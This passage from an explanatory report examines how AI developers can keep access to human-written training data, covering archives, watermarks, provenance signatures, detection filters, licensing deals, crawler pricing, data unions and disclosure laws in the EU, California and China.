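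Developers can train directly on an archive of human text without anyone else's cooperation, and the archive can preserve what models might otherwise lose. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, keeping the original data was enough to stop the error of small language models from growing. But an archive that ends in 2022 can't keep models up to date on later events, new programming languages, or changes in how people write and what they value.

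### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark marks text as AI-generated while the model is writing it. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule redivides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step, and the program makes the green ones slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens. The chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million, so such a passage almost certainly carries the watermark. A 20-token passage written by a person would reach at least that proportion of green by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

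Watermarks help a developer remove AI text only if the companies that produce the text use them and let others detect them. Anyone who runs an open model can switch the watermark off, and rewriting the text weakens it, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote something. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws relying on them, or on detection after the fact, will be adequate.

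They suggest verifying human origin instead, with signed records like those of C2PA, an industry standard for tracing where a file came from. The writer's software calculates a short code from the exact text and signs that code with a private cryptographic key. If anyone changes a single letter, the code no longer matches the text.

A signature shows who vouches for a text and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the signer composed the text, because a person can copy a chatbot's answer and sign it. A record from an editor or employer who watched the work being done would be stronger evidence, but it would cost more and require writers to give up some privacy. Both are voluntary, so a developer who accepted only signed text would lose most human writing. Even when a record identifies text as human-written, the developer still needs permission and a reason to use it.

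### Detection as a filter

A developer can also run a detector over newly collected pages and discard those it flags. If models wrote 350 of 1,000 new pages, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the AI pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones would leave about 17 AI pages and 643 human pages, reducing the AI share from 35 per cent to less than 3. With the same rate of false flags, a detector that catches only 70 per cent of the AI pages would leave an AI share of 14 per cent.

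Occasional false alarms matter little when filtering a large training set, though they would be serious for a student accused of cheating. Systematic errors matter more, because a detector that reacts to a certain style removes text by people who write that way and keeps text from any model that doesn't. Short texts are especially difficult to classify. On passages of up to ten words, the detector Binoculars caught 62 per cent of AI texts but also flagged 35 per cent of human ones, so it would be useless for most comments and chat messages.

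A developer could instead favour sites where AI text is rare, such as those with .edu and .gov addresses. But these made up less than 5 per cent of the 2026 pages from the four types of address Pew compared, and a model trained mostly on them would learn little about how people talk outside institutions.

Filtering by origin may also remove useful text. A filter that rejects any text a model wrote or edited would discard the rephrased web pages that helped Kang and colleagues' models, while keeping badly written pages by people.

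### Licensing deals and settlements

A contract can give a developer access to human text that isn't publicly available, and it gives the owner a reason to keep producing it. It binds only the parties who sign it. Most known sums come from company filings or press reports:

| Payer | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Reddit | $203 million in total, under contracts of two to three years (Reddit's 2024 stock market filing) |
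| OpenAI | News Corp | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products (*Wall Street Journal*, 2024) |
| Amazon | *The New York Times* | $20–25 million a year (*Wall Street Journal*, 2025) |
| Anthropic | Authors and publishers | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book (settlement agreed in 2025) |

The Anthropic payment settled a claim that the company had downloaded books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under US law. The sum is therefore weak evidence of what a willing buyer would pay for a licence. At $3,000 for a book of about 125,000 tokens, the text in Olmo 3's main run would have cost roughly $140 billion, so developers could pay such a rate only for a small, carefully chosen part of their data.

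Most licence money goes to whoever controls the text, who is often not its author. Companies that license Reddit posts, for example, contract with Reddit, not with the users who wrote them. Book deals can involve authors more directly. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title to license their books to an AI company for three years.

### Terms that crawlers can read

Individual contracts are impractical for millions of small sites. For decades, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but crawlers don't have to obey it. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025, lets owners add conditions to that file, such as a fee each time a crawler collects a page or a model uses it in an answer.

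In the same year, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for a large share of sites, introduced a way to enforce a charge. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can refuse the request and return a price. The crawler gets the page only if it repeats the request and agrees to pay. This works against crawlers that identify themselves, but one that poses as an ordinary visitor may get through. A charge also can't recover copies that a developer or an archive already holds.

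These systems price a page without checking who wrote it. If the fee is the same for a reporter's investigation and a chatbot's summary of it, the owner earns more by publishing summaries. A buyer who wants human-written text would also need some proof of origin.

### Bargaining as a group

A single writer has almost no bargaining power, because leaving out one person's text makes no measurable difference to a model. In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl proposed that people form unions to negotiate over their data and, if necessary, withhold it together. The organisation behind Really Simple Licensing has a more modest version, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians.

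A strike over data would be weaker than one over labour because strikers can withhold only new work, and their earlier work remains in existing datasets. Their bargaining power would therefore depend on how much developers need recent text, specialist knowledge or fresh judgements. It would fall if synthetic data became a good substitute, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the United States, independent writers who agree on a common price may also break competition law.

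### Disclosure rules

Some governments require developers to reveal what they trained on or to label what their models produce. The three main sets of rules treat synthetic data differently:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| EU template for training summaries | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Whether they generated synthetic data for training, what kind, and which models produced it |
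| California's AB 2013 | Developers who offer generative AI to Californians | Whether development used synthetic data generation. Explaining its purpose is optional |
| China's labelling measures | Services that generate content and platforms that distribute it | Labels on the content itself, both visible and hidden in the file's metadata |

The European Commission published its template for summaries of training data in July 2025. Under the AI Act, developers must provide a summary straight away for models released from August 2025, and by August 2027 for older ones. The template covers every stage of training but requires only broad size ranges, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and no figure for the synthetic share. A reader can learn that a developer used another company's model to generate data, but not whether that data made up 1 per cent of the text or most of it.

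AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their datasets that includes the sources, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and when they collected it. Developers that used synthetic data need only say that they did. Almost every large developer would now have to say this, so the public learns very little from it.

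China's measures on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Platforms must check uploaded files for a hidden label and tell users when content is, or probably is, AI-generated. A developer could use these labels to filter AI-generated text out of a crawl. But the hidden label is stored in the file, so it is lost when someone copies the text into a new document.

None of these rules requires developers to include human text or judgement. The European and Californian rules help outsiders ask better-informed questions about a model's data, and the Chinese rules make some AI content easier to avoid.

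### Do restrictions push developers towards synthetic data?

If human text becomes expensive or hard to reach, developers may generate more of their own training text. Measures meant to protect writers could then reduce demand for their work. Access has already tightened. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, site owners had blocked AI crawlers from at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28 per cent of its most important, actively maintained sources.

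Researchers give scarcity as a reason for using synthetic data. *RePro* (2025) presents its model, which is trained to rewrite web pages faithfully, as a response to the shrinking supply of good human text. Developers can use it to recover some of the text that quality filters usually throw away. Villalobos and colleagues also expected companies to spend more on synthetic data as human text grew scarce. This is evidence that scarcity motivates the use of synthetic data, but it doesn't show how much of the shift is due to restrictions.

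Developers also have reasons to use synthetic data that would apply even if all human-written text were freely available. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable problems in R1's reasoning training, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from them. No archive of human writing contains that much worked reasoning. Olmo 3's developers relied heavily on synthetic text in their second run, although they had used only a small fraction of the available human text. AI comparisons are also far cheaper than human ones.

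Restrictions probably have the most effect on recent news, specialist discussion and other material that a model cannot generate from its existing training data. A developer who loses access to this material has to pay for it, do without it or let the model look it up when a user asks. A large company can afford a licence. University researchers and small developers often rely on public archives, so a site owner who blocks crawlers to put pressure on large companies may shut out these smaller users too.
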